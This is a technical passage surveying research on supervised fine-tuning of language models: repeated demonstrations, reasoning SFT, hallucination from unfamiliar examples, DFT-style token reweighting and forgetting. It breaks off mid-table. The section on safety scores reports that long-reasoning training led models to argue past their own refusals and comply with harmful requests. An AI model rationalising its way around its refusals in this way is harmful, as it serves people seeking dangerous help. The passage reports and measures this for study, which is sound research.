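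The third explanation is that a policy that memorises the recordings closely follows the nearest recorded movement, so it stays in situations the recordings cover and avoids compounding error. Park and Levine favour this explanation but did not test it directly. Their indirect evidence comes from policies that trained on an endless supply of new episodes and differed only in the relative scale of their inputs. These policies had almost identical losses but different success rates. The error in situations the policy itself had reached, measured against a new scripted plan for each one, tracked success better than the loss did. Since no episode was repeated, the experiment involved no overfitting, so it shows that behaviour away from the recordings matters but not that memorising improves it.

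The idea would only partly carry over to language. A robot can often pick up a block that has moved slightly by repeating a recorded grasp, but a model that repeats the solution to one equation will usually get the next one wrong. Repetition is more plausible for features that stay the same across answers, such as structure, tone or the wording of a refusal.

### Repeating long reasoning examples

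Reasoning models learn from long chains of thought, in which a stronger model works through a problem for thousands of tokens before answering. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed amount of training works better with new examples or repeated ones. They updated the model after every example, so the number of updates equals the number of distinct examples times the number of epochs. They scored the models on competition mathematics (the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers) and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

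Kopiczko and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for 51,200 updates in each run. Its accuracy averaged 17% across the tests after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Training on 400 examples repeated 128 times also beat the single pass, by 12 to 26 percentage points depending on the test. Validation loss rose substantially with more passes, but so did accuracy. The learning rate (the size of each update) had been chosen to suit the single pass, so tuning does not explain the gap.

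Much of the gap may come from whether the models finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Taken at face value, these averages imply that the one-epoch model was right in roughly 70% of the answers it finished, and the 32-epoch model in fewer than half. Models probably finish answers to easier problems more often, so this does not show that the one-epoch model reasons better. But the completion rates do suggest that repetition taught the model to finish a long argument, which is the kind of behaviour that an average over tokens hides.

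The content of the examples seemed to matter less. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, possibly because the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem, but suggest that repetition brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, much as Zhou and colleagues had argued for LIMA.

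### The dip and the recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured how a model's scores change during fine-tuning. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with worked solutions. A larger Qwen3 model wrote the solutions, and a program checked their final answers. Training ran for eight epochs of 80 updates each. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output.

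| | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates (one epoch) | 640 updates (eight epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| AIME24 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one epoch of training on mathematics, the model was worse at following instructions than at the start, but after eight epochs it was slightly better. A separate one-epoch run with one-fifth the learning rate did even worse, ending at 40.5% on IFEval. Ren and colleagues argue that some of the evidence that SFT merely memorises comes from training that stopped too soon.

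Answers grew longer as the scores fell, then shorter as the scores rose. On MATH500, the average answer grew from 1,100 tokens to 22,700 after 20 updates, then shrank to 5,300 by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the average reached 27,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many answers must have hit the limit before finishing. The model apparently learned to write long answers before it learned to use the extra length to improve them. This fits the low completion rate that Kopiczko and colleagues found after a single epoch.

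The same pattern appeared with a different teacher and with programming problems instead of mathematics. However, IBM's Granite 4.1 recovered strongly on reasoning tests but only partly on IFEval, where its score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and then rose to 42.3% by the end of training.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of training length, Ren and colleagues trained two models for 640 updates of 32 examples each. One trained on 2,500 examples eight times and the other on 20,000 examples once. The model trained on repeated examples scored higher on AIME24 (61.7% versus 48.0%) and GPQA-Diamond (59.9% versus 46.8%). The single-pass model did better on only one of the nine tests, which involved spotting false statements.

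New data still helped. The default model, which saw all 20,000 examples eight times, scored higher again, at 66.0% and 63.3%. But it also used 256 examples per update, and therefore eight times as much computation, so the extra gain cannot be attributed to variety alone.

### When repetition does harm

Ren and colleagues then tried to make the model overfit. Normally the learning rate shrinks towards zero during training. They doubled the number of epochs, then also kept the rate constant, and finally doubled the constant rate. These are the scores at the end of training:

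| Schedule | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, shrinking rate | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 epochs, shrinking rate | 95.5 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 epochs, constant rate | 94.9 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 epochs, doubled constant rate | 90.7 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Only the last schedule did broad damage. Its AIME24 score peaked at 56.7% after four epochs and then fell to 37.0%, and its programming score ended below that of the untrained model. Its MATH500 score fell only three points from its peak, so a developer who watched only that test would have missed most of the decline. Memorisation may not be the only cause, because the average length of LiveCodeBench answers fell from 26,300 tokens to 13,100 and then rose to 23,300 in the last four epochs, which looks at least partly like unstable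 optimisation.

A milder harm can occur while accuracy on familiar problems holds steady. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100,000 synthetic mathematics examples. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems from the previous section, the model scored 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token, was about four and a half times as high after ten epochs as after three.

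The later model was also more brittle. When Ruan and colleagues added a harmless opening sentence to the prompt, its accuracy dropped to 72.4% on average, compared with 74.1% for the earlier model. The later model's answers were less varied, so it was less likely to solve a problem when given three or more attempts. On six other mathematics and science tests, it averaged 58.1%, compared with 60.2% for the earlier model.

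Nearly half of that last gap comes from one test, MMLU-STEM, where the scores were 17.9% and 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so both models were probably failing to answer in the required form. The same doubt applies to their GPQA experiment, which used only 300 training examples. Perplexity rose about ninefold between the second epoch and the tenth while accuracy stayed at 25%, which is also what guessing would give. The evidence from reworded prompts and repeated sampling is more convincing.

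Loss of variety matters most when RL comes next. If every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. But repeating the demonstrations can also raise the chance of success over several attempts. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems that Olmo solved at least once rose from 40% after one epoch to 74% after 32, presumably in part because the model had learned to finish its answers.

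Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, while Kopiczko and colleagues found gains from training for up to 32. Both can be right because their data differ. A model can easily fit short solutions to school problems in an epoch or two, but it needs many epochs to fit long chains of reasoning. A recommended number of epochs is therefore of little use unless it comes with the kind of demonstration, the learning rate and the model size.

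### Which demonstrations, and which models

Longer training did not make up for poor data. Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions to the same mathematics problems with ones written by people, which were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps. After eight epochs, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 14.0% on AIME24, slightly below its starting score, and its programming score had dropped from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on model-written solutions without the long reasoning gave better results, with 17.0% on AIME24 and 40.3% on programming.

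This is the closest the study comes to testing human demonstrations, but it is not a fair test because the human solutions also differ from the others in completeness and style. It does show that a dataset can fail because of what it contains, no matter how long the training lasts.

Another set of 20,000 examples contained only long reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on it raised the AIME24 score to 41.7%, far above the score from training on short model-written solutions to real mathematics problems. The Countdown examples contain a great deal of trying, checking and backtracking but little mathematical knowledge. InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that started out weaker at mathematics, gained almost nothing on AIME24 from training on the same game. The transfer from the game to mathematics seems to depend on knowledge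 the model already has.

Size had a similar effect within the Qwen3 family. After identical training, AIME24 scores rose from 14.7% to 66.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model, from 12.0% to 47.7% at 8 billion and from 11.0% to 30.7% at 4 billion, but fell from 5.7% to 5.0% at 1.7 billion. The smallest model often imitated the appearance of careful reasoning. In one case it checked the same three numbers dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7% in the full results, although Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative throughout.

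Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems, with the 14-billion-parameter model and the same number of updates. The RL-trained model reached at most 19.7% on AIME24, compared with 66.0% for SFT. The SFT model learned from a larger model's worked solutions, while the RL model had only its own attempts to learn from. The two runs did not use equal amounts of computation, and they caution that the outcome depends on the design of the reward. Still, good demonstrations can show a weak starting model what it would take much longer to find by itself.

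### The fall in safety scores

The training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before fine-tuning, 53.7% after training on mathematics with long reasoning, and 23.3% after training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning. Compliance also rose in the two other models.

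The mathematics cannot be the cause, since both datasets contain it. General helpfulness is also an unlikely cause, because the model trained without long reasoning scored higher on open-ended requests from ordinary users. In the transcripts, the base model often refused briefly, while the model trained on long reasoning began with a warning, reasoned that the request might serve an educational purpose, and then answered it. Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning examples teach the model to persist through obstacles, and that it comes to treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle.

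A phrase-matching program flagged this sort of rationalising in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before any of this training. Across checkpoints of the long-reasoning run, its frequency rose and fell almost exactly with the compliance rate. But the program flags any response that contains more than two phrases from its list, and a longer chain of thought has more room for them, so some of the difference may reflect length.

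These were base models without instruction tuning, so the result does not measure how well deliberately trained refusals survive. It is still relevant to how developers choose a checkpoint, because the training data contained nothing about harmful requests and the reasoning scores did not reflect the change.

### What to measure in place of validation loss

The most direct replacement is to have the model write complete answers to held-out prompts, under the same length limit and sampling settings that users will get, and to score those answers. A verifier can score answers to mathematics problems. Open-ended requests need human ratings or, as in InstructGPT, a reward model trained on them. Recording the share of answers that the model finishes, and their average length, takes no extra work and would have revealed the early trouble in both long-reasoning studies.

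Evaluations should include several checkpoints and the starting model, since a single early measurement may fall during the dip. They should also cover more than the training task. Reworded prompts and repeated samples exposed problems that GSM8K accuracy did not show, and harmful requests exposed others that none of the reasoning tests detected.

The share of training tokens that the model's top guess gets right is an easily measured guide to when to stop training. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, Olmo stopped improving once this share passed about 98%. Their four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best at 96%, after eight epochs, and had lost more than half its accuracy by epoch 128. The longest runs also used the fewest examples, so the decline is not due to repetition alone, but waiting for the model to get every token right would still have meant stopping too late.

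Validation loss can still help to choose between checkpoints that answer equally well. Ruan and colleagues advise taking the one with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is not too high. In one of their two tests, the checkpoint chosen by accuracy alone scored 2.7 points lower on unfamiliar problems than the one chosen by perplexity; in the other, it scored no lower. Averaging the weights of the three-epoch and ten-epoch models produced a model that outperformed both on GSM8K and on average across the unfamiliar tests.

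For robots and agents, Park and Levine's results support measuring error in the situations the policy itself reaches. Their script could produce a correct plan for each of these situations, but human demonstrators would have to supply the correct actions by hand, as in DAgger.

Judging answers also takes more prompts than developers often set aside. LIMA's development set has 50 prompts. With that many, a preference rate of around 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is too large to distinguish one epoch from the next. When the demonstrations concern honesty or refusals and no verifier exists, the number of careful human judgements may limit the choice of checkpoint more than the number of demonstrations does.

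## Demonstrations the model could not have written itself

Ren and colleagues' model learned poorly from human solutions, which were often short and incomplete. A complete and correct demonstration can also do harm if writing it required knowledge that the model lacks. Researchers first raised this concern about facts, and later work extended it to any token to which the model assigns a low probability.

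### Learning to assert unknown facts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Yoav Goldberg argued that training on correct answers can teach a model to make answers up, and credited the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. If the model has already learned the fact a demonstrator gives, training teaches it to use what it has learned. If it hasn't, it can lower its loss by memorising that one answer, which does little harm, or by learning to answer confidently when it lacks the information. Developers can't simply remove the questions that carry this risk, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

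For example, take the question "Who founded the Harwell Brass Band?" and the demonstrated answer "Edith Marlow", and suppose the model has never met the band. It gives a probability of 0.3 to answering with a name and 0.7 to some form of "I'm not sure". If it does give a name, this one has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The loss is then

−log 0.3 − log 0.001 = 1.2 + 6.9 = 8.1

Training on many such questions can remove the 1.2 by teaching the model a single habit of always naming somebody, which every example reinforces. To remove the 6.9, the model must learn a separate fact for each question. When a user later asks about another band the model has never seen in training, it will nearly always give a name, and the name will nearly always be wrong.

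Writing "I don't know" in some of the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because those answers reflect gaps in the demonstrator's knowledge rather than the model's. Goldberg notes that the same mismatch arises when a model learns from another model's answers. The student learns to make up facts by imitating answers that only the teacher had the knowledge to give, and it learns to decline questions that it could have answered.

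RL scores the model's own answers, so an invented answer usually scores badly. This discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores worse than "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the model loses nothing by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. Goldberg suggests a graded reward of this kind but warns that it is hard to get right. RL also can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never outputs it, so some supervised examples may have to come first. The technology site The Decoder reports a related complaint from Schulman, that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better but not by how much.

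Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's made-up answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Relabelling those examples should therefore change how the model responds to questions it can't answer reliably. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) linked hallucination to overfitting on fine-tuning examples.

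Readers of Goldberg's note raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store the new fact. Goldberg's argument allows for this, because it is about how the model answers questions outside the training data. The second was that, in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the SFT models made things up less often than the RL-trained ones. But OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts, and Goldberg's argument does not apply to such tasks.

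### When the demonstrator can see more than the model

Some demonstrations depend on information that even a larger model could not have learned from any amount of pretraining. For example, a customer-service agent might look up a parcel on a second screen and type "Your parcel is at the Leeds depot". The transcript contains the question and the reply, but not what was on the screen. A model trained on such transcripts learns to name a depot even though it has no way to find out which one is right.

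If half the parcels are at Leeds and half at York, a perfect imitator that cannot see the parcel's record names each depot half the time and is wrong half the time. In the transcripts, the parcel was at Leeds whenever the agent wrote "Leeds", because the agent could see the record. Supervised training on these transcripts therefore teaches the model to treat its own random choice of "Leeds" as evidence that the parcel is there. The model continues as though the location were certain, perhaps with the depot's opening hours, when the correct probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues analysed such errors in 2021 as delusions in sequence models.

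"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (de Haan et al., 2019) describes a related mistake, in which the learner attributes the demonstrator's action to the wrong cue. If agents always type "I've checked your account" before giving a location, a model may learn that writing this sentence makes it acceptable to give one. It will then write the sentence without having checked anything.

Adding more transcripts does not help, because they all omit the screen the demonstrator was looking at. Developers can instead record what was on the screen, or include the look-up as a tool call, so that the reply follows from text in the model's context. Human demonstrations are especially prone to this problem because people often use information that is not in the prompt, whereas a teacher model usually works from the same prompt as the student.

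### The identity behind Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Missing facts and hidden records both appear in the loss as improbable tokens, but other tokens are improbable only because the demonstrator phrased something differently. Several recent methods reduce the influence of all improbable tokens, whatever the cause. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which many of the other methods build on. The paper starts from the same rewriting of SFT as RL that Jiang and colleagues describe, in which only a word-for-word match earns a reward.

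Let y* be the demonstrated response. The SFT gradient is a sum over every response y that the model could write, in which only y* counts:

SFT gradient = −Σ 1[y = y*] × ∇log π(y)

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) turns the sum into an average over responses sampled from the model:

SFT gradient = −average of { 1/π(y) × 1[y = y*] × ∇log π(y) }

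This is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an additional weight of 1/π(y). Wu and colleagues argue that the weight becomes excessive when the model finds the demonstration improbable, and that this produces disproportionately large gradients, unstable training and overfitting to rare matches. To cancel it, DFT multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability p:

DFT loss = −Σ [p] × log p

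The software treats the p in brackets as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the change takes one line of code.

### Where the argument fails

As in the earlier example of the sky, the rarity of a match exactly offsets its large weight. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) sets out this cancellation in general form. SFT multiplies the gradient of every demonstration by 1, while DFT multiplies it by the demonstration's probability. An algorithm that sampled responses until one matched the demonstration would have very noisy gradients. SFT avoids this noise by taking the match directly from the dataset.

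The gradient is not extreme either. A model gives each possible token a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) states that the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for that token. Training therefore pushes the logit up with a strength of 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1. DFT pushes it up with a strength of p(1 − p).

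| Probability of demonstrated token | Weight in the identity (1/p) | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues write the SFT gradient as 1/p times the gradient of p, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. The weight 1/p is 50 times larger for a 1% token than for a 50% token, but the gradient on the token's logit is only about twice as large. The derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so the 1/p cancels and leaves 1 − p, which stays below 1 however small p is.

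The identity applies to whole responses, so the correction that follows from it is to multiply the loss by the probability of the whole response, rather than weighting each token separately. When Wu and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, its average score on five mathematics tests was 15.8%, down from 15.9% before training. Whole-response probabilities are so small that the model had almost nothing to learn from. Weighting each token separately gave 31.6%. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the identity token by token, which fits per-token weighting better, but the weight still cancels against the sampling probability.

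There is still a weaker case for DFT. SFT pushes about 100 times as hard on a token the model gives 1% probability as on one it gives 99%, so its updates are driven mostly by the least likely tokens. Li and colleagues point out that these may be new information, interchangeable wording, formatting habits or errors, and that SFT treats them all the same. A bounded push on the logits also doesn't guarantee a small change to the model's weights. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variance of the gradient's size was 4.85 for SFT and 2.61 for DFT. However, DFT scales down every token's loss, and multiplying all the gradients by any constant below 1 would also reduce their variance.

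### Why DFT may help with mathematics

Whatever the merits of the derivation, DFT beat SFT on all five models in Wu and colleagues' main experiment. They trained each model for one epoch on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged its scores over five tests. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math's average rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. On the 2024 AIME problems, SFT lowered its score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. In a separate check on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates they tried.

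Better demonstrations narrowed the gap between SFT and DFT from 13.6 points to 9.0, although longer training may account for some of the change. Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for three epochs on checked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. SFT reached 29.2%, up from 18.0% with the original data, and DFT reached 38.2%.

DFT's advantage may come less from how it handles tokens the model finds unlikely than from sharpening the model's predictions. Suppose 60% of demonstrators complete a sentence with "blue" and 40% with "grey". SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. DFT follows the gradient of the demonstrated token's probability rather than its logarithm, so it in effect maximises 0.6 × p(blue) + 0.4 × p(grey), which is highest when "blue" has a probability of 1. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this sharpening,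 with DFT soon concentrating nearly all the probability on the top token.

Wu and colleagues sampled answers at random, at a temperature of 1, and sharper probabilities directly raise scores in that kind of test. Lowering the temperature would also sharpen the SFT model's probabilities without retraining, so a comparison at low temperature would be a fairer test of what each model had learned.

In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, selected by rejection sampling. Ordinary SFT on these solutions gave an average of 24.0%, and DFT gave 35.4%. Sharpening can explain this difference, but protection from foreign demonstrations cannot, because the data contained no unfamiliar knowledge or style.

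### When down-weighting prevents learning

Wu and colleagues also tested DFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Accuracy was 31.2% before training, 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. They concluded that DFT tends to reinforce answers the model was already likely to give, so SFT remains the better choice for teaching new facts. But accuracy counts only right answers, so these results don't show whether SFT also led the model to make up more wrong ones.

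DFT doesn't solve Goldberg's problem either. In the brass-band example, the model initially has a probability of 0.3 of giving a name at all, and the particular name has a probability of 0.001. SFT pushes these up with strengths of 0.7 and 0.999, and DFT with strengths of 0.21 and 0.001. DFT therefore still teaches the model to answer confidently, but teaches it almost nothing about the answer itself.

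DFT's weighting also reinforces itself, because a token that starts out improbable gets small updates, so it stays improbable and its updates stay small. *PriFT* (2026) tracks one training example through fine-tuning and finds that many of its likely tokens quickly approach a probability of 1 while many unlikely ones stay near 0. This may do little damage in mathematics, where Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT left least probable were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* warns that in medicine the improbable token may be the one that carries the content.

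It may also be the start of a refusal. Suppose a model complies with one kind of harmful request 99% of the time, and the demonstrations are refusals. If the opening is a choice between two tokens and each training step moves their logits in proportion to the gradient, DFT needs about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise the probability of refusal from 1% to 50%. Starting from 0.1%, it needs about 128 times as many. Human demonstrations matter most for alignment where the model would otherwise do something else, and DFT weakens the effect of those demonstrations most.

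Sabbaghi and colleagues try to preserve learning from improbable but useful tokens. They show that training should ideally give a token more weight when the demonstrator assigns it a much higher probability than the model does. The demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, so they substitute a constant, 0.93, based on how confident models typically are in their own answers. Their weight is highest for tokens of intermediate probability and zero for those above 0.93. A token with a model probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.07, compared with 0.01 under DFT and 1 under SFT. They report better results than either method on mathematics and code, but the weight still approaches zero for the most improbable tokens, so wholly new facts would remain hard to teach.

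Li and colleagues describe a related method, EAFT, that also considers how sure the model is of its alternatives. An improbable token may be worth learning where the model has no strong preference, while one that contradicts a confident prediction may be noise. But a demonstration that corrects a confident mistake or a confidently harmful answer also looks like noise by that standard.

Their own method, SCALE, runs ordinary SFT unchanged, then adjusts how strongly the resulting changes to the model affect each token, to make its predictions more certain. On three models, its average score across mathematics tests was 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT's. Their analysis of a simplified choice between a right and a wrong answer indicates that making predictions more certain should help if the right answer is already the more likely one and do harm otherwise.

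### Importance-weighted, proximal and anchored losses

Importance-weighted SFT, which Qin and Springenberg proposed in 2025, weights each demonstration by comparing the model with a reference model. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, it scored 39.6% against DFT's 37.2% on the larger Qwen2.5-Math model, but scored lower than DFT on the other four models. On the smallest Llama model, it also did worse than plain SFT.

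*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* limits how fast a token's probability can rise instead of how much the token counts. Once the probability exceeds 1.28 times its value in a recent copy of the model, the token has no further effect until the copy is refreshed. This slows the learning of unlikely tokens but doesn't prevent it. A 1% token can reach 50% after about 16 copies if each period takes it just to the limit. In one run the researchers never refreshed the copy, and the model's AIME score rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%, compared with 22.1% for SFT. The tokens that most often hit the limit included "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of the long reasoning that the demonstrations were meant to teach.

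Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep DFT's weights and add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty uses the forward direction, so it discourages the model from dropping tokens that it used to consider plausible. These are the main out-of-domain results, in per cent:

| Method | Model and training data | Test | Before training | SFT | This method |
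|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | Seven tests outside mathematics | 59.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Proximal | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | Same seven tests | 52.7 | 50.5 | 59.3 |
| DFT | Llama-2-7B, 10,000 medical questions | Medical part of MMLU | 30.5 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Importance-weighted | Same | Same | 30.5 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Anchored | Same | Same | 30.5 | 33.5 | 46.4 |

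Much of the proximal method's advantage comes from IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions. The Llama model scored 69.8% on it after proximal training and 33.5% after SFT. Without IFEval, the average advantage over SFT shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.8 for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama. Models trained with the proximal method also learned slightly less mathematics than those trained with SFT. A warm-up with ordinary SFT reversed this but lowered IFEval scores to about the SFT level, so the method seems to involve a trade-off between learning mathematics and following instructions.

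The medical results are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues call MMLU out-of-domain, but its medical questions differ from the training questions mainly in that they come from a different exam. The model's initial score was also close to the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may reflect learning to answer in the required form. In another of their tables, DFT scores only 22.8% on the same test. DFT's weakness on medicine also disappeared with 100,000 training questions, when it averaged 38.1% across three medical tests, compared with 35.7% for SFT and 40.0% for the anchored method.

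On their programming tests, DFT left the same Llama model at 19.8%, slightly below its starting score of 20.3%, while SFT raised it to 26.4% and the anchored method to 27.0%. Here the anchor made up for the harm done by DFT's weighting, but the result was only slightly better than plain SFT. The anchor also more than doubled memory use in full fine-tuning and lengthened training by about a quarter. Even so, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model with the anchored loss, using the anchor to prevent the drift that DFT alone can cause.

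The compatibility-aware method that Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026 applies DFT's idea to whole demonstrations as well as tokens. It computes the model's average loss per token on each demonstration and compares that with the rest of the batch. A demonstration whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets 37% of its normal weight, and one whose loss is two standard deviations above gets 14%. Later in training, the method can replace a few of the most surprising demonstrations with answers the model writes itself.

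Zhou and colleagues report gains over DFT on mathematics, code and problems with images, but they include no test labelled out-of-domain. Three of their five mathematics averages for the new method do not match the scores they summarise. They set the replacement of demonstrations to begin after 3,000 updates, but the DFT experiments they say they followed used one epoch on 100,000 examples, which takes only about 390 updates. The published procedure does not check that a replacement answer is correct. If the discarded demonstration was a refusal that the model had failed to learn, the model's own answer could put the unwanted behaviour back into the training data.

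*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes the experiment closest to alignment. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses and ratings came from AI models rather than people. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preferred responses, using either SFT or the proximal method, and then on pairs of better and worse responses. After the first stage, the SFT model won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, and the proximal model won 11.8%, both corrected for length. After the second stage, the shares were 17.0% and 23.3%. The milder proximal stage apparently helped the model learn more from the pairs.

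## How far each method moves the model, and what it forgets

The anchored loss penalises divergence from the starting model, on the assumption that a model keeps more of its abilities if it stays close to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this assumption for SFT and RL in *RL's Razor*. They found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL for the same gain on a new task, that distance from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets under either method, and that RL stays close because it samples on-policy. Experiments from 2026 show that gentler SFT removes much of the difference.

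### The trade-off between learning and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, in which the model must write the right call to a piece of software. For each task they trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and other settings. They trained some with SFT and others with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score on six unrelated tests of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation and checked whether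 it could still open and close drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best old-task score each method could reach at each level of new-task score. Comparing single runs would reveal very little, since a cautious run learns little and forgets little. With RL, old-task scores stayed nearly flat as the new task improved, whereas with SFT they fell. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a large drop in old-task scores, while in chemistry and tool use those scores fell sharply only as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off with 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models.

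DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. The researchers kept only demonstrations with the right final answer, so wrong answers cannot explain the results in either subject.

All of this concerns retention, which is separate from transfer to new domains. A model can forget little and still fail when the rules of its task change.

### KL divergence as a predictor

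To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 3 the answers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all correct. Most requests to a language model also have many equally good answers. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, using 500 images for each. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5.

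Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in KL(starting model ‖ tuned model), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, as did runs with the two sets of labels, even though one set led to more forgetting than the other. KL in the opposite direction gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in its internal activations 0.52 to 0.55.

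The R² was 0.71 for the language models, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. KL is a convenient measure because it needs only prompts from the new task, and nobody can list everything a language model might forget. However, they do not explain why a large shift on chemistry questions should damage an unrelated ability.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out one popular explanation, that RL changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. Other researchers had observed this, but Shenfeld's team found that it came from the low-precision number format used in training, which rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performance was identical.

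### The four-way test

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of on-policy sampling from that of training against bad outputs with four methods, all applied to the chemistry task:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes down incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
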